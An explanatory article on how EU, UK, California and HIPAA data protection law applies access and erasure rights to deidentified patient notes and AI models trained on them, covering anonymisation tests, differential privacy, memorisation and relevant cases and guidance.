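# Access and erasure rights over deidentified data used to train AI models

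## What deidentification removes and what the two rights require

Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people rights over the information that organisations hold about them, including data used to train AI models. The right of access lets a person obtain a copy of her data, and the right to erasure lets her require the holder to delete it on certain grounds. Developers who train on sensitive records usually deidentify them first by removing or altering names and other identifying details. This protects the people in the records, but it also removes the information the developer needs to find a person's record when she asks to see or delete it.

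Suppose a hospital group trains a language model on the deidentified notes of 1,000,000 patients. One patient, with 40 notes in the collection, asks for a copy of her data and later asks the group to delete it. The group's care records still have her name, but the training set (the texts the model learned from) contains no names, and the model itself is a file of numbers. The group is the controller, the law's term for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, so it has to answer her requests.

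### Degrees of deidentification

Deidentification covers a range of methods, and what the hospital can do for the patient depends on which one it used. The lightest removes names, addresses and record numbers from each note and leaves the rest. Her notes still give her age, her diagnoses and the dates of her admissions, and perhaps mention that she keeps bees and fell off a ladder in March. A neighbour could recognise her from these details, and the hospital could identify her by comparing the stripped text with its original notes.

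More often a hospital replaces the name with a code, puts the same code on all 40 notes, and keeps a table, called the linking key, that shows which code belongs to which patient. The legal term for data in this state is pseudonymised. Anyone who holds the key can look up the patient. The shared code has a drawback for her, though, because it joins 40 notes into one long record. The longer a record is, the more likely it is to be unique, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators.

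If the hospital then destroys the key, nobody can look her up any more, but her 40 notes remain under one shared code. Someone who recognises one note can therefore find the other 39. If the hospital also removes the codes, recognising one note no longer leads to the others.

The heaviest treatment is aggregation, where the hospital keeps totals and discards the individual records. A table of diagnoses by region contains no individual patient's data to copy or delete. Totals can still reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report puts the pay of the five on one team at €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The regulators place trained AI models near this end of the range, as data that represents correlations in the original records, and warn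 that some attacks can extract individual data from models their makers had thought were anonymous.

EU data protection law stops applying to data, whatever it is called, only when the data is anonymous, meaning the likelihood of anyone identifying a person in it is insignificant. The EDPB tells controllers not to describe data as "de-identified" while people in it remain identifiable.

### What access and erasure require

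The right of access in Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a person ask a controller whether it processes personal data about her and, if it does, obtain a copy. She may also learn why the controller uses the data, who received it, how long it will be kept and, if she did not supply it herself, where it came from. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises AI developers in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) to include in their response the annotations and metadata attached to a training record. These could interest a patient more than the rest of the response, because she can get her original notes from the hospital's records office, but a label such as "probable alcohol misuse", added by someone preparing the training set, may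 exist nowhere else.

Ausloos, Mahieu and Veale, in *Getting Data Subject Rights Right* (2019), a submission to the EDPB, treat access as the precondition for the other rights, because a person who does not know what a controller holds can hardly judge whether to ask for its deletion. Restricting access therefore weakens the other rights too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would give controllers more room to refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The GDPR part of that package was still before the Council, where the member states negotiate, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* reported on it in June 2026.

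The right to erasure in Article 17 is narrower than its popular name, "the right to be forgotten", suggests. The controller must delete personal data without undue delay only if one of the listed grounds applies. The patient would have a ground if the hospital had relied on her consent alone and she withdrew it, if the hospital no longer needed the data for its original purpose, if it had processed the data unlawfully, or if she objected and the hospital had no overriding reason to continue processing it. Even then, a controller may keep data that another law requires it to keep, which will usually include care records for a period of years. It may also refuse if deletion would make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it, and a hospital has a better claim to that exception than most AI developers do.

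The controller has one month to respond to a request under either right, and it can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. After deleting data, it must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Ausloos and colleagues argue that the hospital could not answer a deletion request by anonymising the patient's notes more thoroughly and keeping them. A controller either deletes data or does not, whereas anonymity comes in degrees and can weaken as reidentification techniques improve. They add that people want deletion for reasons other than secrecy. The patient may distrust the hospital's commercial partners and not want them to learn about people like her, even from data that does not name her. However, the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the right to erasure no longer applies once anonymisation succeeds.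 The EDPB's 2026 draft does not settle the point, because it expressly gives no guidance on provisions that mandate erasure. Of Ausloos and colleagues' two arguments, the one from distrust looks stronger, because even perfect anonymisation would not address it.

Both rights depend on the holder being able to connect a record to the person asking. For access, the match must be reliable, because a hospital that sends a patient someone else's psychiatric notes has broken the law. For erasure, it must also be complete, because a hospital that finds only 31 of a patient's 40 notes has not deleted all her data. Article 11 of the GDPR exempts a controller from both duties if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless she supplies information that makes identification possible.

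### The first statement of the conflict

*When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) gave the first full account of how deidentification conflicts with these rights. The GDPR obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems. Veale, Binns and Ausloos argued that engineers had read this mainly as a duty to keep data confidential, and had produced data that a determined outsider could trace to a person but the controller could not easily trace. An attacker can tolerate mistakes and may have stolen databases to match against, while a controller answering a legal request must make almost no mistakes and may have no skill in reidentification. In one study they cite, researchers trying to recognise phones that disguise their hardware address succeeded roughly 20 to 50 percent of the time. That rate is high enough for tracking, but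 too low for a controller that must hand over one person's data and nobody else's.

One of the two cases was a Wi-Fi trial on the London Underground. For four weeks in late 2016, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transit agency, logged more than 500 million Wi-Fi connection requests from phones passing through 54 stations. Each request carried a MAC address, a number that identifies the device. TfL added a secret string called a salt to every address, then ran the result through a hash, a one-way function that turns an input into a fixed code. An employee had produced the salt by typing at random without looking. Because TfL used the same salt throughout, each phone kept the same code for the whole trial, and its movements formed a track. The salt was in effect the linking key, and TfL destroyed it on the day collection ended.

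TfL then said it considered the data anonymous and could not complete any access request. But when someone requested the dataset under freedom of information law, TfL refused, saying it was personal data because matching it with other sources might identify people. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they left passengers unable to see or delete data that strangers might trace to them.

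The other case concerned Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple stored recordings under a random identifier generated by the device. The identifier lasted until the user switched Siri off, so most people kept the same one for the life of the device. Veale asked for his recordings, and Apple refused, saying it had not built a tool to retrieve them. Veale and colleagues criticised this explanation because databases are designed to retrieve data. They also noted that Apple kept users' contacts and family relationships alongside the identifier, which would make many people easy to recognise.

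Both organisations have since changed their practice. TfL made the collection permanent in July 2019 and now keeps its hashing key so that it can follow patterns over time, according to its notice *Wi-Fi data collection*, last updated in June 2023. TfL could therefore technically match a passenger's MAC address to its records if she supplied it. It still refuses access, now on the ground that a MAC address does not prove who was carrying the phone on any given journey. It holds the coded records for two years and after that keeps only aggregates. The new ground would not help the hospital much, because a hospital's code belongs to a patient whose identity its staff recorded, and other people are rarely treated under her name.

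Unlike TfL, Apple weakened the link. In January 2025 Apple (2025) still described the identifier as associated with a single device. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, says the identifier now rotates several times an hour, and *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, says the same of the audio Apple stores for users who opt in. Apple never built the retrieval tool, which would now return only a fraction of an hour of someone's requests at a time. Apple may keep transcripts for up to two years and use them to fine-tune its speech and translation models. The deletion controls described in these notices cover the history on the user's own device. Neither TfL's change nor Apple's has made it easier for a person to obtain or remove what the organisation holds.

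### Where a request can land

The patient's letter contains one request, but her data is in several places. The care records are the easiest to handle. Her name is on them, so staff can copy them in an afternoon, and retention law will probably forbid deleting them.

The CNIL accepts that a developer has no need to know who is in its training data and need not keep identifiers solely to answer requests, though the developer should accept identifying details that people offer. If the hospital finds the 40 notes in the training set, it can copy or delete them like any other text, but deleting them does not change a model already trained on them.

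The CNIL says developers generally cannot identify which of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, correspond to a particular person. Exceptions include support vector machines, an older type of classifier that stores some of its training examples in the model. For other models, the CNIL wants controllers that still have the training data to consider retraining wherever the burden is proportionate, and it allows them to collect requests and retrain periodically. In *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, a slide deck hosted by the EU's cybersecurity agency, Meiko Jensen calls retraining from scratch unlikely for large language models. Further training to remove one person's information, a form of machine unlearning, sometimes fails, and the developer still has to replace the copies already in use.

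Last, the CNIL counts a model's output as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. When the output draws only on what a user typed into the prompt, that user is responsible for it, not the provider. Staff could respond to an access request by asking the model about the patient, but Jensen notes that the reply may be incomplete or wrong. Deidentification makes this problem worse because the patient's name was never in the training data, so staff would have to prompt the model with her circumstances instead.

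### How a model holds on to an example

The trouble with the weights comes from how training works. A language model starts with random weights. It predicts each next word in a passage, and a procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Training repeats this with other passages, many millions of times. Each of the patient's 40 notes leaves a small trace spread across all the weights and combined with the traces of other people's notes, so no part of the file holds her notes.

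Most of what the model learns this way is general. For example, it learns from thousands of notes that patients on blood thinners need regular tests. But a model can also retain specific passages, sometimes word for word, which is called memorisation. This happens more readily with repeated text, and clinical notes repeat a lot because doctors paste the same history from one visit to the next. Removing the patient's name does not prevent memorisation. A model that has memorised the paragraph about the beekeeper and the ladder can reproduce it for anyone who types its opening words, and a reader who knows her will recognise her.

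### The model with her and the model without her

The usual way to tell general knowledge from something a model learned from one patient is to compare a model trained on all 1,000,000 patients with one trained in the same way on everyone except her. If both complete the sentence about the ladder equally well, the first model did not get it from her notes. If only the first model completes it well, the information came from her notes.

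The EDPB recommends the same comparison for deciding whether data relates to a person when nobody can trace how an inference was made. It asks controllers to imagine a dataset D that includes John Smith's data and a copy D′ without it. If an inference about Smith works as well using what the controller produced from D′ as it does using what it produced from D, the inference rests on facts about the population and not on his data. For example, a bank may learn from old loans that people with certain attributes tend to default, and apply this to a new customer who was never in the records. The resulting inference is about her but was not drawn from her data.

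Several practical questions about the patient's request reduce to comparing a model trained with the patient's record to one trained without it. Membership inference is a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether the record was in the training set. Unlearning is an attempt to turn the first model into the second. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, the same data gives a slightly different model each time, so the proper comparison is between the range of models that training could produce with the record and the range it could produce without it.

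Differential privacy turns the comparison into a guarantee. Let M be a training procedure, let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that no outcome may be much more likely with the person's data than without it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely. At ε = 0 her data makes no difference, and larger values allow a larger difference. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails, and developers keep it close to zero. They usually meet the condition by capping how far any one example can move the weights and adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

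To derive the limit on membership inference, let S be all the models that lead a given test to answer "she was in the training set". The left side is then the test's true positive rate, the share of members it detects, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. So for any test, including those not yet invented, the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, δ near zero and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a test can detect at most about 0.27 percent of members, or 27 of 10,000 patients in the training set.

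The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same false positive rate, the ceiling reaches 100 percent once ε passes about 6.9, where e^ε is 1,000, and the formula no longer rules anything out. The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person's data". Developers often apply the definition to single records, which here means one of the patient's 40 notes. Going from a training set with all her notes to one with none takes 40 steps, each allowing a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 per note, that multiplies to e^40, or about 2 followed by 17 zeros, so the formula no longer limits how reliably her membership can be detected. To cover her, the hospital would have to treat all 40 notes as one unit, which requires knowing during training which notes belong together.

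The limit on what an attacker can infer from the model also applies to the hospital. If the model has a strong patient-level guarantee, the hospital cannot learn from the model whether the patient was in the training set, so it has to answer her from its records.

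## Deciding whether the rights still apply to the data and the model

Access and erasure rights apply only to personal data, so before the hospital looks for the patient's 40 notes, it has to decide whether they are still personal data. The answer can depend on who holds them. Suppose the hospital has given a copy of the deidentified notes to an outside developer, which trains its own model on them and has never seen the original notes or the linking key. The patient could send both organisations the same request but have a right to an answer from only one. Each organisation also has to decide whether the rights apply to its model.

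### The same notes in two organisations' hands

The leading EU case arose from the 2017 forced sale of Banco Popular Español by the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They proved who they were in one online form and commented in another. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could not see the names. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with the codes but without the database linking them to people. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data.

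The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them, arguing that coded data is personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters some other way, such as by checking the comments against other data. Lawyers call this the relative approach, as Chiara (2025) does in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, a note on the case. The Court decided the case under the regulation that binds EU institutions, but EU law requires courts to interpret that regulation and the GDPR alike.

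The hospital is in the SRB's position and the developer is in Deloitte's. The Court also reasoned that the law cannot impose a duty that depends on knowing who someone is if the organisation has no way of finding out. If the developer really cannot identify the patient, it does not have to give her a copy of her data or delete it.

The developer can lose this protection by giving the notes to a third party that might be able to identify patients from them. The notes then count as personal data, both for that transfer and for everything the third party does with them.

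The Court of Justice still set aside a lower court's ruling for the SRB on the complaint itself and sent the case back. The lower court had ruled that way because nobody had checked whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. But the duty to inform people of the recipients of their data arises when the controller collects it, so only the controller's point of view matters in deciding whether the data is personal. The hospital must therefore tell patients about the developer even if the notes are anonymous in the developer's hands. The Court ruled only on the duty to inform, but the same reasoning should let a patient learn the developer's name through an access request, because that request also belongs to her relationship with the hospital.

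In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court explained that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Clinical notes are full of doctors' opinions, so a note about a patient may also be personal data about the doctor who wrote it.

### Testing whether a dataset is anonymous

The EDPB turned this case law into a procedure in its draft guidelines of July 2026. It treats a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish her from others in a given context and so treat her differently, even without knowing her name. In one example, a street contains several people in black suits and several people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog, so that description identifies him. "The beekeeper who fell off a ladder in March" could also identify someone in a small town.

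The controller then asks whether anyone holding the data could identify the data subject by means they are reasonably likely to use, including hiring a specialist. The EDPB warns controllers not to rely on a lack of motive to identify someone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

The technical part of the procedure has three criteria, one of which is No Record Isolation. A dataset meets it if no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. A record here means all the data known to relate to one person, so the patient's 40 notes are one record if they share a code. Clinical notes will almost always fail this criterion, because hardly any two patients have the same history in the same words.

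No Linkage concerns whether someone could connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB thinks a dataset is likely to meet this criterion if its information was never recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with similar information. One example is a set of answers to an opinion survey that asks for no demographic details. Clinical notes are unlikely to meet this criterion too, because the same facts appear in the hospital's care records, in letters to family doctors and often in insurance claims.

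To meet No Inference, the data must not support any conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the whole population. Learning that someone is in the dataset can be enough. In the EDPB's example of data about a rowing club, finding out that Alex is in the data reveals that Alex is a member. Similarly, learning that a patient is in a training set drawn from the hospital's addiction clinic reveals a diagnosis, while learning that they are in one drawn from all 1,000,000 of its patients reveals little.

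Footnote 43 of the guidelines gives a technical version of the comparison between datasets with and without John Smith's data. Let D be the original data, D′ a copy without the patient's records, and A the anonymisation process. An observer combines A(D) with whatever else he knows and estimates the chance that some fact about the patient is true, such as that she has been treated for alcohol misuse. He then does the same with A(D′). Suppose his estimate from A(D′) is 6 percent, because 6 percent of similar patients have had that treatment. If his estimate from A(D) is also about 6 percent, he has learned only about people like her. If it is 90 percent, he has learned something from her records, and the data fails the criterion. For cases in between, the EDPB looks for a difference large enough that someone might act on it.

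The comparison also works for a model, with training as process A, but it requires the original data and a second training run without the patient's records. The hospital could do this for one patient at great expense, and the developer could do it only if it still had the notes. Differential privacy with a strong patient-level guarantee avoids the second run, because it limits in advance how far any one patient's data can change the model.

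When the original data is gone and nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB lets the controller argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge. Others can challenge that argument.

A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the controller must investigate further and, in particular, check whether the isolated or linked records would let anyone pick out an individual.

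A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it assumes that if a method of identification exists, someone will be able to use it, which is easier and errs towards treating data as personal. Under the contextual approach, it lists everyone who might obtain the data and considers what each could do with it. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the controller may miss someone. The EDPB says that outsiders cannot use the simplified approach to prove conclusively that data is personal, so the patient could not win a dispute with the developer just by showing that someone could recognise her notes.

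### Applying the test to the hospital and the developer

The deidentified notes are fairly clearly still personal data for the hospital. It keeps the original notes, so it could identify the patient by comparing the texts even if it destroyed the linking key. The EDPB confirms that a controller who makes data anonymous only for a recipient must still treat its own copy as personal data and meet all its obligations.

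The developer's position depends first on whether it uses the notes for the hospital's purposes or its own. If it trains a model on the hospital's behalf and instructions, it has to judge the notes from the hospital's perspective, so they are personal data for both. The EDPB takes this view to prevent controllers from escaping the law by outsourcing the work. The developer's own perspective counts only if it decides for itself what to do with the notes. The EDPB gives the example of an independent research institute that receives excerpts from hospital records, which do not identify anyone by themselves, and never returns them.

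An independent developer would fail under the simplified approach, so it has to rely on the contextual one. In an EDPB example, a research institute holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, abbreviated postcode and medical information, and has deleted the originals. The institute assumes that the table might leak. Its staff, hackers and the authorities could then get hold of it, but none of them would know that a particular person was in it. Relatives who do know would probably never see the table.

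This reasoning is much weaker for clinical notes. If a note describes the patient's bees, her ladder and her injuries, a reader could recognise her without already knowing that she is in the collection. That reader could be an employee of the developer who lives in her town, or a hacker with access to the local newspaper's archive. If even a few people with unusual histories are recognisable from their notes, the whole collection counts as containing personal data unless the developer separates those notes and handles them differently.

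The developer's claim also depends on things outside its control. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares data that is anonymous unless someone combines it with information on the company's own servers. The servers are poorly protected, so the company has to assume that thieves could get both. A developer's notes might likewise be anonymous only while the hospital's care records are secure. A contract forbidding the developer to identify patients helps, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition because the parties can change or ignore it. If identification becomes easier, data that was anonymous becomes personal again, and the rights apply to it.

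A developer could plausibly claim that a short table with coarse categories is anonymous. It would struggle to claim this for free text from a million patients, and should expect to have to handle access or erasure requests from them.

### When the controller cannot find the person

Data can be personal and still be hard to trace to the person asking. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 11 GDPR*, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep, obtain or process extra information just to comply with the GDPR.

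If the controller can also demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, it must tell her so where possible. Articles 15 to 20, which cover access, correction, erasure, restriction of processing, notice to recipients and data portability, then do not apply unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. According to an article on misreadings of Article 11 from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the controller must first explain clearly that it cannot identify her, then consider whatever she offers, and can refuse only if that is still not enough. The rest of the GDPR, including its security rules and the need for a legal basis, applies throughout.

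The hospital could try to use the rule by arguing that searching its care records for matching text would mean processing extra information only to comply with the GDPR. The argument would help it little, because the patient can request her original notes from the records office and then give them back to the hospital as the information that identifies her. The developer has a better claim to the exemption, since it has nothing to match her name against, but she could send it the same notes.

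Article 21, the right to object, is not on the list. It lets a person object, on grounds relating to her particular situation, when a controller relies on its legitimate interests or on a public task. The controller must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB states in its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that this right applies whenever an AI developer relies on legitimate interests.

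The right to object therefore still applies under Article 11, but it has limited effect in practice. Article 12(2) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse requests under Articles 15 to 22, which include objections, if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person. Even without that provision, a controller cannot stop using notes it cannot find. If the hospital has already destroyed its codes and given the notes away, an objection to the developer may achieve nothing. An objection works best before deidentification, when the hospital can leave the patient's notes out of the next export. Controllers cannot rely on Article 11 to ignore objections at that stage, because the names are still there.

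### Anonymising a record instead of deleting it

A controller that receives a valid deletion request may prefer to remove the identifying details and keep the rest. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a joint investigation by 32 data protection authorities in 2025, in which 764 controllers answered a questionnaire. The authorities found that controllers commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. One authority suggested that some controllers see anonymisation as simpler because of the limits of older information systems.

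Many controllers anonymised data poorly when responding to deletion requests. Some only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which the EDPB says does not satisfy a deletion request. Some large organisations used weak masking, while some mid-sized ones used strong methods. Each authority chose which controllers to question, so we cannot tell from the findings what share of all controllers make this mistake, but it is widespread enough that several authorities found it independently.

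The report is less clear about whether anonymisation would count as erasure if a controller did it well. In a footnote, the EDPB cites an earlier judgment in which the Court of Justice described erasing exam scripts as destroying them. But the best practices it found in some controllers' handling of backups include making sure that personal data is "deleted or fully anonymised", which treats the two as equivalent. It also criticises coding and masking for falling short of anonymisation, and never says that anonymisation is inadequate. Most controllers will conclude that good anonymisation is acceptable, and regulators seem unlikely to punish them for relying on it.

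That conclusion would not help the hospital much. As long as it keeps the care records, which retention law will probably require, it can match the altered training notes to the originals. The notes are therefore not anonymous to the hospital, and altering them has not removed her personal data from the training set. The hospital would have to take the 40 notes out. A company that reduces its customers' data to totals and has no other copy has a much stronger case that it has complied.

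### Whether the weights contain personal data

The same question arises for the model. Hamburg's data protection authority gave the answer most favorable to developers in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model does not store text. Training breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model retains only numerical relationships between them. A surname might become three fragments that also occur in thousands of other words. On this view, no single token or weight refers to a person, unlike an account number or customer code. The authority accepted that models sometimes produce personal data, but argued that this does not prove the data was stored, and that extracting it on purpose took too much effort to count as a means reasonably likely to be used.

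Denmark's authority took the same position, according to an IAPP article by Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University. Under that position, rights cannot extend to the model itself, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. People would still have rights over the training data and the model's inputs and outputs.

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for a common position, and in December 2024 the EDPB rejected the claim that AI models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Some models hold personal data by design, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. The EDPB pointed out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form only a machine can read.

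Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, data protection authorities should judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely both that someone could extract her personal data from the weights and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider everyone who might gain access to the model, and may expect more rigorous testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. If a developer's documents do not show that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority can find it in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

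The EDPB has the better argument on storage. A compressed or encrypted file can contain personal data even though it has no readable name in it. If a model can reproduce the paragraph about the beekeeper word for word, its weights contain that information in some form, even if only in small fragments. Hamburg's point about effort is more serious, because the GDPR does ignore unlikely means of identification. But the effort required depends on the attack and the model, so this point supports testing each model rather than adopting one rule for all of them. Attacks have also improved since 2024.

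The EDPB agrees with the other authority that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then shows that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, and the earlier breach should not affect that use. The patient could complain about the training, but she could not use her GDPR rights to stop a hospital abroad from running the finished model.

France's CNIL turned the EDPB's opinion into instructions in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Anyone who trains a model on personal data must assess whether the GDPR applies to it, and in most cases must attack the model to find out. The CNIL lists the warning signs that make testing necessary:

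- rare or unusual records, which models tend to memorise first
- repeated passages
- many weights relative to the amount of data
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specialised collection, with personal data
- a training method without a privacy guarantee such as differential privacy
- a model that generates text similar to what it learned from

The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on coded medical reports to help doctors write new ones. The hospital first tries simple queries and finds that they extract personal data from the public text. It can stop there and assume the medical reports are equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. If it stops, it has to protect the model as though anyone could get the patients' data out of it.

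A developer whose model is not anonymous can put it inside a system that restricts access and filters the output. The CNIL requires attack tests on every such system. If the attacks fail to extract personal data, it accepts that using the system may fall outside the GDPR. Whoever holds the model itself remains subject to the GDPR. A doctor typing into a hospital's writing tool might therefore have no duties under it towards a patient whose data trained the model, while the hospital that holds the model would still have them.

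A claim that a model is anonymous can also turn out to be wrong. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer may have to treat the extraction as a data breach and notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer may avoid blame if it tested the model properly and nobody could have foreseen the attack. In serious cases, the CNIL can still order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

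Regulators acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that passing a test shows only that the model withstood the attacks the developer tried. If the developer rejects a patient's request because the model is "anonymous", she has to trust tests that the developer chose and ran, unless a regulator reviews the results. Still, each alternative is worse for either the patient or the developer. Hamburg's rule would deny her any claim over a model that reproduces her notes, and treating every model as personal data would give her claims over models that contain nothing about her.

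### Whether rights over cleaned training data are worth having

European regulators tell developers to remove as much personal data as possible from their training text, and also to honour access and deletion requests about that text. Moerel objects that if developers follow the first instruction, there is little left for the second to apply to.

Moerel also doubts that the requests would achieve anything, since deleting a passage doesn't change existing models and may not change the next one's output. The CNIL suggests that people send a copy of the document they are asking about so that the developer can search for it. Moerel replies that the developer has probably cut up and altered the document, so failing to find it would not prove that the developer had not used it. The EDPS wants developers to keep traceable records of the personal data they process, but she thinks such records would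 undo the deidentification. She also opposes the opt-out lists proposed by the EDPB and the CNIL, on which people would name websites they do not want developers to copy. She thinks these lists go further than the right to object requires and place the burden on individuals, most of whom will never sign up. She wants developers to clean the data well and block harmful output, and regulators to inspect how they do it.

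Moerel is right that some requests are futile, and that a developer who searches and finds nothing may give false reassurance. But her argument assumes that the cleaning works, and the EDPB's investigation found many controllers whose anonymisation had failed. She partly concedes this, since language models need text about people to learn how sentences about people work, and developers therefore cannot remove every trace of them.

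Blocking output would also help the patient less than it would help most people. A developer can tell its system not to answer questions about a named person, but the patient's name is not in the notes. The developer would have to block descriptions of a beekeeper with a particular injury, and she would have to give the developer those details first. Deleting the 40 notes from the training set would at least keep them out of the next model and out of any leak of the dataset. Moerel's proposal suits a chatbot trained on public web pages better than it suits a model trained on medical records.

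### California and HIPAA

US law focuses more on what the holder has done and promised than on what each possible recipient could work out. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see and delete personal information held by larger businesses, but excludes deidentified information. Information is deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to that consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to reidentify it, and contractually bind any recipients to the same rules. The Act makes this contract part of the definition, whereas the EDPB treats contracts only as support for technical measures.

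California's act also has an equivalent of Article 11. It does not require a business to reidentify information it does not normally hold as personal information, or to keep data in a linkable form to answer requests. The act has no general clause like the European one that restores the rights when the person supplies identifying details.

California has taken the opposite position to Hamburg on models. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including compressed and encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information. Legislators settled whether a model can contain personal information while European regulators were still arguing about it. The amendment does not explain how a business should delete one consumer's information from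 such a system. It also refers only to whether a system can output personal information, and does not address how much effort an attacker would need to extract it.

Medical data mostly falls under a federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule allows two methods of deidentification. One is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training concludes, and documents, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. This resembles the EDPB's contextual approach, except that the expert only has to consider expected recipients, not thieves or foreign intelligence agencies.

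The other route, called Safe Harbor, is a checklist. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most location details and all dates more precise than a year, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The patient's notes would fail because they give her admission dates. If those dates were cut to years, the notes might pass even though they still mention the bees and the ladder, depending on whether the hospital knows that these details would identify her.

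Under HIPAA, data can still count as deidentified if a hospital puts a code on each record so that it can reidentify patients later, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how the code works. In the EU, the same file would be personal data for the hospital, and patients could ask for their records.

HIPAA gives patients a right to see the records used in their care but no general right to have them deleted, and the Privacy Rule, including its right of access, does not cover properly deidentified notes. California's act also exempts patient data deidentified under HIPAA, but it forbids reidentifying the data except for purposes such as medical treatment and research. An American patient in the same situation would therefore usually have no claim to the training notes against either the hospital or the developer.

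### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a definition of personal data more favourable to developers. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, which appears to repeat the SRB judgment. But the proposal added that information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would have weakened the Court's rule on passing data on and let a developer share the notes more freely without taking on duties to the patient.

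The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. The IAPP reported that they wanted the definition to state what personal data is, because they feared that defining it by what it is not would create uncertainty. They also opposed letting the Commission decide through secondary legislation when coded data stops being personal.

The Council of the EU dropped the new definition in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February. In comments published by Table.Media as *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed the return to the existing definition as the Court interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but was open to another way of addressing the issue. The digital rights group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), called the changes a step back from the brink but still asked legislators to reject the whole package. According to Truth on the Market,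 a compromise text of 21 May also left out the new definition.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, examined the package in an October 2026 paper. In a summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (Lawgent, 2026, last updated 25 November), he welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition, which he considers contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but reports that attempts to revive it continue. He also warns that other proposals under discussion would weaken the rights to information and to object.

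As of early December 2026, the existing definition and the SRB judgment still apply to the patient's letter. If the Commission's wording returned, it would change little for the hospital, because the hospital can identify her from its own records. The developer would gain most, because it could disregard what later recipients of the notes might discover about her.

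## Finding one person's records in a deidentified training set

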